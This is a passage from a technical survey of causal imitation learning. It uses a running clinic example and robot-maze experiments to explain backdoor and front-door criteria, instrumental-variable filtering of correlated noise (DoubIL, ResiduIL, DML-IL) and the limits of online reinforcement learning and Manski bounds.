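The π-backdoor criterion looks only at the arrows. If no set of inputs passes, the probabilities in the expert's data may still single out a policy that matches. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the action X affects the reward Y only through a recorded variable W, while a hidden variable affects both X and Y. Suppose, for the moment, that the data include the reward. The effect of setting X then follows from the expert's records by what is known as the front-door formula:

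P(y | do(x)) = Σ_w P(w | x) Σ_x′ P(y | w, x′) P(x′)

The first factor gives the effect of the action on W, which the hidden variable doesn't influence directly. The inner sum gives the effect of W on the reward, and averaging over the expert's actions x′ removes the distortion that the hidden variable causes.

In their numerical example, the expert obtains the reward with probability 0.82. The formula gives 0.82 for always choosing X = 0 and 0.18 for always choosing X = 1, so an imitator that always chooses X = 0 matches the expert's performance. An ordinary clone chooses X = 0 as often as the expert does, 82 per cent of the time, and obtains the reward with probability 0.70.

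In imitation the reward is usually missing, so the imitator needs a surrogate, a recorded variable through which all of the action's influence on the reward passes. If the imitator reproduces the distribution of the surrogate, it also reproduces the distribution of the reward. With two actions and a yes-or-no surrogate R, the imitator has to choose X = 1 with probability

π(1) = [P(R = 1) − P(R = 1 | do(X = 0))] / [P(R = 1 | do(X = 1)) − P(R = 1 | do(X = 0))]

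This works only if the data reveal the effect of the action on the surrogate and the answer lies between 0 and 1.

Even if the original clinic's imitator could see recoveries and had the results of a trial, it would need to treat a fraction (0.635 − 0.55) / (0.60 − 0.55) = 1.7 of its patients to match the doctor's recovery rate of 0.635, which is impossible. For the less accurate doctor, whose rate is 0.59, the same formula gives the 80 per cent that the imitator couldn't find before. Recovery data and trial results can therefore make imitation possible if the expert makes little use of the hidden variable, but not if the expert uses it so well that every policy without it does worse.

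Zhang and colleagues also tried the method on a problem where W is an image of a handwritten 0 or 1. Their imitator's reward distribution differed from the expert's by 0.0634, compared with 0.1900 for a clone that reproduced the expert's action frequencies. They report that problems solvable this way are common, but their evidence comes from synthetic data.

### Several decisions in a row

Most tasks require more than one action, so whether an input is safe for one decision can depend on the other decisions. Suppose the clinic sees each patient twice. At the first visit, the doctor judges severity by eye, with the usual accuracy of 0.9, and decides whether to start the drug. The first dose is too small to affect recovery. Between the visits, a laboratory result arrives that reveals the patient's severity. At the second visit, the doctor continues the first decision, and recovery depends on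 this second treatment in the usual way.

If the imitator made only the second decision, either the first treatment or the laboratory result would be a safe input, because each blocks the path from the second treatment back to severity. If the imitator makes both decisions, the first treatment is no longer safe, because the imitator has to choose at random whether to start the drug. A second decision that copies the first is then random too, and the recovery rate is 0.575. If the second decision uses the laboratory result instead, the imitator treats 90 per cent of severe patients and 10 per cent of mild ones. Its guess at the first visit no longer matters, so the recovery rate rises to 0.635.

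The sequential π-backdoor criterion generalises this reasoning. For each action X_i, the designer redraws the diagram as if the imitator were already making all later decisions. This means deleting the arrows into those later actions and replacing them with arrows from the imitator's chosen inputs. In the redrawn diagram, one of two conditions must hold:

- The inputs for X_i block every path between X_i and Y that remains after deleting the arrows out of X_i.
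- X_i no longer has any effect on Y.

In the two-visit clinic, the second decision meets the first condition. The first decision meets the second condition only if the second decision uses the laboratory result.

Checking every combination of inputs would take exponential time, so the paper gives an algorithm, FindOx, that works backwards from the final outcome. It builds a set of variables that stop affecting the outcome once the imitator takes the right later actions. It then finds the smallest group of recorded variables that separates this set from everything else. Each decision's inputs come from that group and the earlier actions that still matter, limited to what is available at the time. If any action falls outside the set, the problem is not imitable. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, and the paper proves that this criterion is also complete.

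An older criterion for sequences of decisions is not strict enough, because it treats the expert's earlier actions as given. In one of the paper's examples, the expert's first action matches a hidden coin toss, and the second copies a later observation that combines that toss with another hidden one. The reward depends on both actions and the second toss, so that the expert always succeeds. The problem meets the older criterion, but the imitator succeeds only half the time because it must choose its first action without seeing the first toss.

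This example is built to be as damaging as possible. The paper also tests imitators on 10,000 randomly drawn models for each of four diagrams. For a diagram in which a later action can make up for an earlier one, the average difference in reward between expert and imitator was 0.04 per cent with the sequential criterion and 0.26 per cent with all available inputs, so the wrong inputs did little harm on average. The criterion protects against the worst case, but these simulations give no reason to think that the worst case is common.

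### Adding knowledge about contexts and measurements

An arrow in a diagram may represent an influence that applies only in some contexts. Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash (2023), in *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations*, consider a driver who chooses a speed partly by the speed limit, which is missing from the imitator's data. In heavy traffic the driver moves with the other cars and the limit makes no difference, so the arrow from the limit to the driver's speed disappears, along with the hidden path that includes it.

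The method draws a separate diagram for each context, applies the π-backdoor criterion to each diagram, and combines the resulting policies. The expert is imitable only if the criterion holds in every context. This condition is also sufficient if only other context variables affect the context variables. In the driving problem, the criterion holds in heavy traffic but fails in light traffic unless something else, such as cruise control, removes the limit's influence.

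Using the extra knowledge can require much more computation, because the number of contexts can grow exponentially. Jamshidi and colleagues prove that deciding imitability with such knowledge is NP-hard, so a fast method for all cases is unlikely to exist. But in random diagrams with up to hundreds of variables, using just three context variables noticeably increased the share of imitable problems. In a simulated problem where the ordinary criterion fails and no surrogate exists, their method obtained an average reward of 1.358, compared with 1.367 for the expert and about 1.19 for two ordinary clones.

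The hidden variable may also be measured with error. Suppose the original clinic's files contain a blood test that indicates severity correctly 90 per cent of the time. The path X ← S → Y doesn't run through the test result, so the test can't block it and the doctor is still not imitable. Yet a clone that uses the test reaches a recovery rate of 0.613, compared with 0.575 for a clone without it. If the clone moves to a hospital where the test is right only 60 per cent of the time, its rate drops to 0.585. Bo and Ghassami's method, described in the previous section, is meant for cases like this, where exact imitation is impossible and the measuring devices may change.

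### The ant, the compass and the wind

Until recently, researchers had tried these methods only on short problems with few variables. Tagor and colleagues applied them to two simulated robots that need hundreds or thousands of steps to cross a maze. The first is the ant described earlier, with its hidden orientation and unreliable compass. The second is a humanoid with 21 controllable joints. The humanoid's imitator can't observe how fast the body's centre of mass is moving, and hidden earth tremors disturb its vibration sensor.

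The compass is a collider. The ant's orientation and the wind both affect it, and it affects nothing else. Including it opens the path

X ← orientation → compass ← wind → Y

An imitator may learn, for example, to turn right whenever the compass points east, because the two happened together under the wind in the demonstrations. When the wind changes, an imitator that follows this rule runs into walls. The causal methods therefore leave out the compass and use the ant's position, joint angles and velocities.

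Finding the safe inputs for a whole maze is slow because the number of inputs grows with every step. The exact calculation took about four hours for 2,000 steps. Tagor and colleagues instead solve the problem for a short stretch and reuse that solution at each step of the episode, so that each decision uses only the last k steps. With k = 10 for the ant and k = 2 for the humanoid, the calculation took seconds.

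They prove that the shortcut gives safe inputs under two assumptions. Every relevant influence on a step, including those that arrive through chains of hidden causes, must originate within the last k steps, and the causal structure must be the same at every step. They argue that simulated physics satisfies both, because each state depends on the previous one and outside forces have brief effects. However, the wind in the maze blows in gusts, and a gust that lasted longer than the window would violate the first assumption. In their tests on the large ant maze, windows of one to ten steps worked best, and most methods did much worse with no history or with a hundred steps.

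They combined the safe inputs with four ways of learning:

- Causal BC is behavioural cloning from the safe inputs.
- Causal GAIL, which Kangrui Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2023, extends the approach to inverse reinforcement learning, where the imitator infers a score from the expert's behaviour and learns to do well on it. A second network learns to distinguish the imitator's behaviour from the expert's, and the imitator learns to fool it.
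- Causal SQIL gives the imitator a reward of 1 for every step in the expert's recordings and 0 for every step of its own, and it learns which actions lead to the most reward in the long run.
- Causal IQ-Learn estimates the long-run value of each action in a way that makes the expert's behaviour consistent with maximising some reward.

All except Causal BC practise in the environment during training. Each has a non-causal counterpart that uses every recorded variable, including the compass or the vibration sensor. The table gives the percentage of attempts that reached the goal.

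| Method | Ant, medium maze | Ant, large maze | Humanoid, medium maze | Humanoid, large maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 87.6 | 55.9 | 33.8 | 7.0 |
| Causal BC | 77.9 | 39.8 | 10.4 | 8.0 |
| Causal GAIL | 74.1 | 7.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Causal SQIL | 90.7 | 45.0 | 24.7 | 8.0 |
| Causal IQ-Learn | 84.3 | 58.9 | 19.1 | 3.0 |
| BC | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| GAIL | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SQIL | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
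| IQ-Learn | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 0.0 |

On the medium ant maze, every causal method reached the goal in at least 74 per cent of attempts, while the non-causal methods never did. On the large maze, safe inputs were not enough. Causal BC followed the expert's route at first and then drifted off it, as clones tend to do over long tasks. Causal GAIL rarely completed the route during training, so it learned little about the last part. The two newer methods did better, and each slightly outperformed the expert on one of the ant mazes. Tagor and colleagues suggest that training in varied wind made these imitators a little more robust than the expert.

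The humanoid results are weaker. On the medium maze, the best causal method succeeded in 24.7 per cent of attempts, compared with 33.8 per cent for the expert. On the large maze, the expert succeeded only 7 per cent of the time, and each imitator made only 100 attempts, so Causal SQIL's 8 per cent can't be reliably distinguished from ordinary cloning's 5 per cent. Tagor and colleagues attribute the expert's low success rates to the wind and the tremors, which the expert can't see either. They think the non-causal methods did a little better here than on the ant mazes because the tremors are less disruptive than the wind.

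### What the result depends on

The non-causal methods failed because the researchers changed the wind between training and the final test. Under the training wind, these methods collected about as much reward as the causal ones, and sometimes more, because the compass was useful there. A designer who tested both versions under training conditions would see no reason to leave out the compass, and would be right if the wind were certain never to change. Tagor and colleagues argue for using a diagram because ordinary testing cannot reveal the problem before deployment.

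The size of the failure also depends on how badly the wind disturbs the compass. The table shows the strongest disturbance. At 15 per cent of that strength, three of the four non-causal methods succeeded in about 80 per cent of attempts on the ant's medium maze, similar to the causal methods. At 50 per cent, ordinary cloning succeeded in 30.6 per cent of attempts and GAIL in 40.0 per cent, while SQIL and IQ-Learn were already at zero. Tagor and colleagues acknowledge that the compass could help when there is no disturbance, so leaving it out then could reduce success.

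Tagor and colleagues use a one-step example to argue that a method designed to withstand changing conditions cannot replace the diagram. A robot can take an exposed route, which succeeds only in calm weather, or a sheltered one, which succeeds three quarters of the time. During training the wind blows a quarter of the time, so the routes are equally good, and the expert takes whichever one it is facing. The imitator doesn't know which way it is facing and has a compass that the wind reverses. In deployment the wind blows three quarters of the time.

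| Imitator | Success in training | Success in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.750 | 0.583 |
| Clone without the compass | 0.750 | 0.583 |
| Clone with the compass | 0.721 | 0.517 |
| Always takes the action the expert most often took at that compass reading | 0.688 | 0.396 |

Many robust methods give some situations more weight than others during training. This cannot change the last imitator in the table, because it already makes the best prediction of the expert's action in every situation. Its error is in how it uses the compass, which reweighting does not affect. Tagor and colleagues respond similarly to the suggestion that a large sequence model could learn what to ignore. The compass improves the model's predictions during training, so optimizing the training objective does not lead the model to ignore it.

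However, the mathematical guarantee does not cover the maze results. Tagor and colleagues concede that full imitability fails when the ant's orientation is hidden, because the expert uses it and no recorded variable fully replaces it. They argue that the remaining inputs contain enough information to approximate the expert. The experimental success rates support this for the ant, but the theory doesn't indicate how good the approximation will be in another environment.

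The approach also requires someone to know the diagram. The researchers built the mazes, so they knew that the compass affected nothing else. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* lists this requirement as a limitation but calls it unavoidable because any agent facing hidden variables needs some knowledge that its observations don't contain. Tagor and colleagues add that methods without a diagram make other, stronger assumptions, for example that hidden noise is simply added to the expert's action.

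The reply is fair, but a wrong diagram can give false confidence. In the version of the clinic where imitation succeeded, the patient's appearance had no effect of its own on recovery. Suppose instead that the doctor was partly responding to frailty, which shows in a patient's appearance and makes the drug less effective. The path from the doctor's choice through frailty to recovery would then stay open, and cloning from severity would no longer be certain to match the doctor. The imitator's records of severity and treatment could be the same in both clinics, so collecting more of them would not reveal that the diagram was missing an arrow.

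## Removing noise that the human did not see

A designer who cannot draw a complete causal diagram may still know how a hidden disturbance behaves. For example, wind pushes a drone off the heading its pilot chose, and each gust eventually dies down. If the push adds to the pilot's action and fades within a known time, older parts of the recording can help to filter it out. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues developed this approach in *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (2022). Another of their examples is a car with sticky brakes. They suggest that such disturbances are one reason why imitators trained on large datasets sometimes learn plainly wrong policies.

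### How noise gets from the action into the state

Suppose a pilot is trying to fly straight while a steady wind pushes the drone to the left. The recorded heading is the pilot's intended heading plus the push. The wind moves the drone to the left of its line and keeps blowing, so the next recorded heading also points further left than the pilot intended. The recording therefore tends to pair positions on the left with headings to the left. A clone can learn from this to turn left when it is on the left, although the pilot was steering back towards the line. On the next windy day, the clone turns left while the wind also pushes it left, so it strays further than the pilot did.

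The noise has to persist for this to happen, since the errors would average out if the wind changed independently at every step.

Swamy and colleagues suggest that persistent noise makes some clones keep repeating an action. De Haan and colleagues had blamed confounding for similar behaviour. Repeating an objection by Spencer and colleagues, Swamy and colleagues argue that the learner in De Haan's experiments saw everything that influenced the expert, so no hidden variable was involved. They attribute those clones' failures to situations that were rare in the recordings.

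A clone learns E[a | s], the average recorded action in state s. Swamy and colleagues aim for E[a | do(s)], the average action the expert would take if someone placed them in state s. DAgger learns the same average by asking the expert for actions, whereas their method needs only recordings.

### A linear example

Let the state s be a single number, such as the distance from a target, and let the expert's rule be to multiply it by θ = −0.5. The recorded action also contains noise w, and the next state is the action plus some unrelated noise n:

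a(t) = θ·s(t) + w(t), with w(t) = e(t) + e(t−1)

s(t+1) = a(t) + n(t)

The shocks e and n are all independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Each shock e affects two actions in a row, like a gust that lasts two steps. The learner observes only s and a, and must estimate θ from them.

Ordinary regression estimates θ as Cov(s(t), a(t)) / Var(s(t)), where the covariance, Cov, measures how strongly two quantities vary together. The calculation has three steps:

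- Cov(s(t), w(t)) = 1. The shock e(t−1) was part of the previous action, which produced s(t), and it is also part of w(t). The two have no other shock in common.
- Var(s(t)) = 8/3. The next state is θ·s(t) + w(t) + n(t), so in the long run the variance V satisfies V = θ²V + 2 + 1 + 2θ·1 = 0.25V + 2.
- Cov(s(t), a(t)) = θ·8/3 + 1 = −1/3.

The estimate is (−1/3) / (8/3) = −0.125, a quarter of the true value. More data would reduce the uncertainty in the estimate without correcting this error.

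Now use the previous state, s(t−1), as an instrument:

- Cov(s(t−1), w(t)) = 0. The noise w(t) consists of e(t) and e(t−1), and neither had occurred when the system reached s(t−1).
- Cov(s(t−1), s(t)) = Cov(s(t−1), a(t−1)) = −1/3, by the previous calculation.
- Cov(s(t−1), a(t)) = θ·(−1/3) + 0 = 1/6.

Dividing the last covariance by the one before it gives (1/6) / (−1/3) = −0.5, which is the expert's rule.

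An instrument must be related to the learner's input, as the covariance of −1/3 shows it is here, and unrelated to the noise in the action. Swamy and colleagues split the second condition into two requirements: the instrument must be independent of the hidden cause, and it must affect the action only through the current state. A pilot who steered by the drone's drift over the last few seconds as well as its present position would violate the last requirement.

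A variable's role depends on the question. In Shao's thesis, recorded fuel prices are an instrument for estimating how ticket prices affect sales, because they influence sales only through the ticket price. When the goal is to imitate the expert, unrecorded operating costs are the noise that hides the expert's pricing rule.

The difference between the two estimates, −0.125 − (−0.5) = 0.375, is the average noise in the action when the state is 1. Swamy and colleagues prove that this holds in general, so a large gap between an ordinary clone and an instrument-based policy suggests persistent noise and shows in which states it matters most.

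### DoubIL and ResiduIL

A realistic policy is a network with many inputs, so dividing two covariances is no longer enough. The general requirement is

E[a′ − π(s′) | s] = 0

where s is a recorded state and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The learner's errors must average out to zero for every value of the previous state. Such an equation is called a conditional moment restriction.

DoubIL needs a simulator. It first trains an ordinary clone, which is biased. Starting from each recorded state, it uses the clone and the simulator to generate several possible next states. It then trains a second policy so that the policy's average action over these simulated states matches the next action in the recording. The noise in the simulated states is unrelated to the gusts that shaped the recorded action, so the second policy can't use that noise to predict the action.

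The averaging is essential. In the linear example, regressing the recorded action on one simulated state at a time would give a slope of about −0.008. The paper's short summary of the algorithm omits the averaging, but its implementation draws four or eight simulated states for each recorded one.

ResiduIL needs only recordings. It trains two networks against each other. One looks at the previous state and tries to predict how far the policy's next action will be from the expert's. The other is the policy, which changes until its errors are no longer predictable. In symbols, the policy π minimises and the predictor f maximises the average of

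2(a′ − π(s′))·f(s) − f(s)²

The best predictor is f(s) = E[a′ − π(s′) | s], so the contest ends when the moment restriction holds.

Swamy and colleagues tested both methods on a simulated moon lander, half-cheetah and four-legged robot. They added a fresh random shock and the previous step's shock to each action, as in the linear example. Both methods came closer to the expert's rule than behavioural cloning, and on the two walking robots they nearly matched the expert's performance once they had enough data. Each average comes from four runs, and the researchers chose noise that fits their assumptions.

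The hidden cause affects both the state and the action, so no set of inputs satisfies the π-backdoor criterion. Swamy and colleagues can still identify the expert's rule because they assume that the noise is added to the action, which a causal diagram does not specify. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes this as a stronger assumption about the hidden variable than a related setting requires. If the noise multiplied the action instead, the recordings would in general only give bounds on the rule.

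### Noise and private information in one recording

DoubIL and ResiduIL treat every hidden influence as noise. The framework of Shao and colleagues also lets the expert act on private information. The target is the averaged policy π_h introduced earlier, which depends on the history h(t). A clone that uses the full history misses this target, because the history also contains traces of the noise ε:

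E[a(t) | h(t)] = π_h(h(t)) + E[ε(t) | h(t)]

To remove the last term, Shao and colleagues assume that the noise has a horizon k, after which it is independent of its earlier values. They use the history up to k steps ago, h(t−k), as the instrument. Averaging both sides over everything that happened since then makes the noise term zero, because the current noise is unrelated to events that long ago. What remains is another conditional moment restriction:

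E[a(t) − π_h(h(t)) | h(t−k)] = 0

The noise in the linear example has a horizon of 2 by this definition. Going back one step was enough there because the noise reached the state only through the action. Shao and colleagues allow noise to disturb the state directly, so they go back the full k steps.

Their algorithm, DML-IL, has two stages. A first network learns to generate the most recent k steps of a recording from the steps before them. A policy network then learns to match the next action, given these generated steps and a few real ones from before them. The generated steps do not show the particular gusts that affected the recording, while the real ones contain evidence about slower private information such as the season. DML stands for double machine learning, a technique that keeps errors in a first estimate from distorting a second. In the version used for the experiments in Shao's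 thesis, the recordings are in several groups, and the network that generates steps for one group trains only on the others. Under standard conditions, the estimation error then shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N samples.

Shao and colleagues tested DML-IL on simulated ticket pricing and on three simulated robots: an ant, a half-cheetah and a one-legged hopper. The robots had to match a target speed that varied during the episode and that only the expert knew. Each imitator received 40 recordings of 500 steps each. The researchers varied the noise horizon from 1 to 20 steps and scaled the reward so that a random policy scored 0 and an expert without noise scored 1.

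In ticket pricing, behavioural cloning scored close to 0 with or without history, and its actions were orders of magnitude further from the expert's than DML-IL's were. ResiduIL removed much of the noise but could only price for an average season, so it scored between the two. DML-IL did best on all four tasks. With a noise horizon of 10, it scored 0.72 on the half-cheetah and 0.62 on ticket pricing.

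These results depend on the method used to solve the restriction. Shao and colleagues tried two alternative solvers. One did well on tickets, but both failed on the ant, with errors only slightly below those of the clones. They attribute the failures to the many dimensions of the ant's states and actions and to the instability of the two solvers.

### What the theory guarantees

When the policy sees the full history, the moment restriction alone cannot separate the target from the biased clone. An ordinary clone's errors average out to zero for every complete history, so they also average out to zero given any earlier part of it, and the clone satisfies the restriction. ResiduIL avoids this problem because its policy sees only the current state, not the instrument. In the linear example, the errors of the clone that multiplies the state by −0.125 have a covariance of 0.125 with the previous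 state, which exposes the bias. DML-IL's advantage in the experiments presumably comes from how it generates its training data and from limits on what its network can represent.

The same gap affects the guarantee. Shao and colleagues bound the difference between the expert's total reward and the imitator's over T steps by

T²·(c·ε·ν + 2δ)

Here ε is how far the policy violates the moment restriction (not the noise ε above), and c measures how sensitive the noise distribution is to small shifts in the action. δ measures how much of the private information cannot be inferred from the history. ν, called ill-posedness, measures how weak the instrument is. It is the largest ratio of a policy's distance from the expert to its violation of the restriction, over all policies the learner might choose. With δ = 0, this is the bound that Swamy and colleagues had proved for noise alone.

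If a policy satisfies the restriction exactly but differs from the expert, ν is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. The clone with full history is one such policy, and the target π_h is another whenever the history does not reveal all the private information. The bound is informative only if the learner's network cannot represent these policies.

Even a finite bound may be too loose to be useful. Over 500 steps with rewards between −1 and 1, the total rewards of two policies can differ by at most 1,000. Since T² is 250,000, the bound improves on this limit only if the expression in brackets is below 0.004.

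### Noise that lasts longer than expected

An instrument fails if the noise lasts longer than the lag. The table repeats the linear example for three kinds of noise and gives the θ that a learner would find with unlimited data. The expert's true θ is −0.5 in all three cases.

| Noise in the action | Ordinary regression | Instrument 1 step back | 2 steps back | 10 steps back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
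| Each shock lasts two steps | −0.125 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Each shock lasts three steps | −0.05 | −6.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Nine tenths of the noise carries over to each next step | 0.32 | 1.82 | 0.65 | 0.90 |

In the second row, one extra step of noise changes the instrument's estimate from the correct value to −6.5, much worse than the regression it was meant to improve on. An imitator that used this value would overshoot the target by more each time until it lost control. The error is large because the previous state is only weakly related to the current one, and dividing by their small covariance magnifies any remaining noise.

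Shao and colleagues measured this risk by telling DML-IL that the noise lasted fewer steps than it did. The true horizon was 10:

| Assumed horizon | Half-cheetah score | Ticket pricing score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.718 | 0.618 |
| 8 | 0.721 | 0.555 |
| 6 | 0.690 | 0.394 |
| 5 | 0.347 | 0.324 |
| 3 | 0.275 | 0.108 |
| 1 | 0.090 | 0.066 |

On the half-cheetah task, a moderate error in the assumed horizon did little harm, but the score halved when the assumed horizon fell from 6 to 5. On ticket pricing, performance worsened steadily from the start. The noise at each step was the average of the last ten random draws, so noise values six steps apart still had a correlation of 0.4. DML-IL worked on the half-cheetah despite this correlation, which suggests that it is less sensitive to such errors than the linear example, at least on some tasks.

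A designer could assume a long horizon to be safe, since any lag beyond the true one still gives a valid instrument, but the instrument weakens as the lag grows. In the first row of the linear table, the correlation between the current state and an earlier one has a magnitude of only 0.125 at one step back, and it halves with each further step. With 10,000 independently sampled transitions, the typical error in the estimate of θ is about 0.07 at one step back and 0.14 at two, so the extra step requires four times as much data for the same precision. Estimates from ordinary regression typically vary by only 0.008, but they center on the wrong value. Swamy and colleagues found the same weakening in a simulation of a brick sliding on a frozen lake, where the instrument became less useful the longer the noise lasted.

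Choosing the lag from the data would avoid this guesswork. Shao and colleagues say that it is generally impossible to verify from recordings alone that an instrument is unrelated to the noise, although indirect tests exist. Shao's thesis proposes, as future work, testing increasingly long lags until one looks valid. Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic. In *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, they build a test for finding a valid instrument when a hidden variable affects actions over several steps, and then learn the policy either with a simulator or from recordings alone. They report that both stages worked in their experiments.

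Comparing lags would catch the mistake in the second row of the linear table, where the answer jumps from −6.5 to −0.5 and then stays there, but not the one in the third row. The noise there fades but never ends, and instruments from far enough back all give 0.9, which is the fraction of the noise that carries over from one step to the next. A learner that took this agreement as proof would mistake the persistence of the wind for the pilot's rule. Any test of the lag therefore requires an assumption about how the noise behaves.

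### Information that filtering cannot recover

In practice, DML-IL separates hidden influences by how long they last, whether or not the human saw them. Private information that changes within k steps leaves little trace in the older history, so the policy averages over it much as it does over noise. This happened in the ticket experiment, where the seasonal pattern changed over about 30 steps. When the noise lasted 20 steps, DML-IL did little better than ResiduIL, which ignores the seasons.

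The experiments also made the private information easy to infer. In the robot tasks, Shao and colleagues rescaled the recorded positions by the hidden target speed so that the imitator could work out the speed from past movement. A real dataset might contain nothing that reveals the private information.

Bo and Ghassami handle a persistent hidden variable without assuming that it ever becomes independent of its past. They use the previous state and a noisy measurement as two separate indicators of what the expert knew. This requires the previous state to affect the action only through the current state and the hidden variable, and the measurement to be related to the states only through the hidden variable. But as described earlier, their policy does not recover what the expert knew about the individual case either.

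In the invented clinic, the doctor's slips are the only noise. A perfect filter would recover what the doctor would have prescribed without slips, but half of those prescriptions would still be for the drug, and the files would still not show which patients were severe cases. The imitator would therefore remain at 0.575.

Filtering can remove part of the expert's reasoning. One of Swamy and colleagues' examples of noise comes from intensive care, where a second condition such as fever changes whether a patient receives treatment. If the doctor noticed the fever and treated the patient because of it, the fever is private information, and a policy that leaves it out copies the doctor less accurately. The recordings do not show whether the doctor did this. Shao and colleagues warn against applying their method throughout healthcare, where the effects of hidden influences on the action are often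 not purely additive.

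## Learning from outcomes instead of copying the human

In the original clinic, none of history, correction, a causal diagram or noise filtering raises the imitator's recovery rate above 0.575, although giving everyone the drug would achieve 0.60. An agent that can treat patients and see who recovers can find this better policy without the doctor, by giving the drug to some patients at random, withholding it from the others and comparing the two groups. Such an experimental agent learns only from its own interventions and ignores what the human would have done. Computer scientists call this online reinforcement learning.

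### Why an agent's own experiments are not confounded

Random treatment removes the link between severity and the drug, as in any randomised trial, so the agent's averages converge to the true rates of 0.60 and 0.55.

Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, extend this reasoning to agents that do not choose purely at random. Their argument has four steps:

1. An online agent chooses its actions from its own observations, sometimes with added randomness for the sake of exploration.
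2. The agent therefore sees every cause of its actions, apart from random noise that affects nothing else.
3. No hidden variable can then influence both the action and the reward.
4. Among situations that look the same to the agent, the average reward after an action is therefore the reward that the action causes. In symbols, P(r | o, a) = P(r | o, do(a)), where o is what the agent observes.

They illustrate this with ice hockey. Half the players are healthy and half the goalkeepers are fit. A player near the goal shoots only if healthy, and scores only if the goalkeeper is unfit. A coach who cannot see the players' health sees half the shots go in. But if the coach orders every player near the goal to shoot, only a quarter of the shots will go in, because half the players are injured. A player who learns from their own shots knows whether they are healthy, so for them both probabilities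 are one half.

Bareinboim and colleagues add that an agent can use data collected under its own known policy to evaluate policies it has never followed. For example, an agent that gives the drug to a random 20 per cent of patients can estimate what would happen if everyone got it.

The argument assumes that the agent sees the causes of its own actions. The drunk gamblers described earlier did not, but Schulte and Poupart reply that a computer program's inputs are known because its interface defines them. The assumption can still fail if people change the program's decisions before they take effect. Suppose the agent in the clinic prescribes by coin flip, and the doctor overrules half of the prescriptions they disagree with. The patients who actually got the drug then recover at a rate of 0.56 and the others at 0.65, which again makes the drug look harmful. Grouping patients by what the agent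 prescribed gives 0.62 for the drug and 0.59 for no drug, which is the right order. The agent therefore has to record its own decisions separately from the treatments that patients received.

Schulte and Poupart concede that their argument does not cover learning from records of other people's behaviour when those people saw more than the learner does. They consider records safe to learn from when nothing is hidden, as when the Go-playing program AlphaGo learned from the games of human masters, since both the players and the program see the whole board. They also concede that even an online agent needs a causal model to answer hindsight questions, such as whether a player's shot would have gone in when the player actually passed and a teammate scored.

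### The limit on what experiments can achieve

An experiment reveals the best action for each situation the agent can distinguish. The highest reward it can reach is the average, over its observations o, of

max over x of E[Y | do(x), o]

If o leaves out information that would change the best choice, the agent cannot recover it by experimenting. In the original clinic, the agent cannot tell patients apart, so the best it can do is treat everyone, which achieves 0.60 rather than 0.55. The doctor, who sees severity, achieves 0.635.

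The limit rises if the agent has better inputs. The table compares this limit with the recovery rate of a clone that uses the same inputs.

| What the learner sees before acting | Clone of the doctor | Best experimental agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.575 | 0.60 |
| A blood test that is right 90 per cent of the time | 0.613 | 0.635 |
| Severity itself | 0.635 | 0.65 |

Learning from outcomes beats copying in every row, because the experimental agent doesn't reproduce the doctor's mistakes or prescribe at random when it is unsure. With the blood test, it matches the doctor, but a weaker test might not help. If the test were right only 60 per cent of the time, 40 per cent of patients with a "mild" result would be severe. The drug helps severe patients twice as much as it harms mild ones, so the agent would still treat everyone and get 0.60.

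Private information doesn't always give the human an advantage. In the hockey example, injured players never score, so telling them to shoot loses nothing. A coach who orders every player near the goal to shoot therefore does as well as players who decide for themselves. The doctor's knowledge, by contrast, matters because it changes which treatment is better.

Experiments can also harm patients. A conventional trial of the drug (with a 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference) would need about 1,500 patients in each group. The average recovery rate during the trial would be 0.575, or about 180 fewer recoveries among 3,000 patients than under the doctor. After the trial, the agent would treat everyone and still do worse than the doctor. Experimenting would make more sense if the doctor were less accurate or the agent had better inputs.

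### What recorded outcomes can establish

The clinic already has a thousand files that show who recovered. These files limit what the drug's effect could be, but they aren't enough to determine it exactly.

Half the patients got the drug, and 52% of them recovered. They contribute 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.26 to the recovery rate if everyone were treated. The files don't show how the other half would have done on the drug. If none of them would have recovered, the overall rate would be 0.26, and if all of them would have, it would be 0.76. Similarly, 75% of the untreated half recovered, contributing 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 to the recovery rate if no one were treated, so that rate is between 0.375 and 0.875.

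These worst-case bounds, which the economist Charles Manski introduced in 1989, require no assumptions about what the doctor saw. They contain the true rates of 0.60 and 0.55 but don't determine which is higher. Neither more files nor different numbers in them would change this. The upper limit for the drug is 1 minus the share of all patients who took it and did not recover. The lower limit for no drug is the share of all patients who went without it and recovered. These are different patients, so the two shares can't add up to more than 1, and the two intervals always overlap.

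### Assuming a limit on hidden influence

An analyst can narrow the bounds by assuming that hidden factors had a limited influence on the doctor's choices, for example that they raised or lowered a patient's odds of getting the drug by at most a factor of Γ (gamma). A Γ of 1 would mean no confounding. In the clinic, the average odds are 1 to 1, but a severe patient's odds are 9 to 1 and a mild patient's are 1 to 9, so the true Γ is 9.

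By Bayes' rule, no type of patient can then be more than Γ times as common in one treatment group as in the other. Of the patients who got the drug, 0.52 recovered and 0.48 did not. It follows that at least 0.52/Γ of the untreated patients would have recovered on the drug, and at least 0.48/Γ would not. The recovery rate from treating everyone is therefore between

0.26 + 0.5 × 0.52/Γ and 0.26 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.48/Γ)

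The table gives the results for several limits. For small values of Γ, the bounds also use the fact that no type of patient can be more than Γ times as common in the other group.

| Assumed limit Γ | Treat everyone | Treat no one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.520 | 0.750 |
| 1.5 | 0.433 to 0.600 | 0.688 to 0.792 |
| 2 | 0.390 to 0.640 | 0.625 to 0.813 |
| 3 | 0.347 to 0.680 | 0.500 to 0.833 |
| 9 | 0.289 to 0.733 | 0.417 to 0.861 |
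| None | 0.260 to 0.760 | 0.375 to 0.875 |

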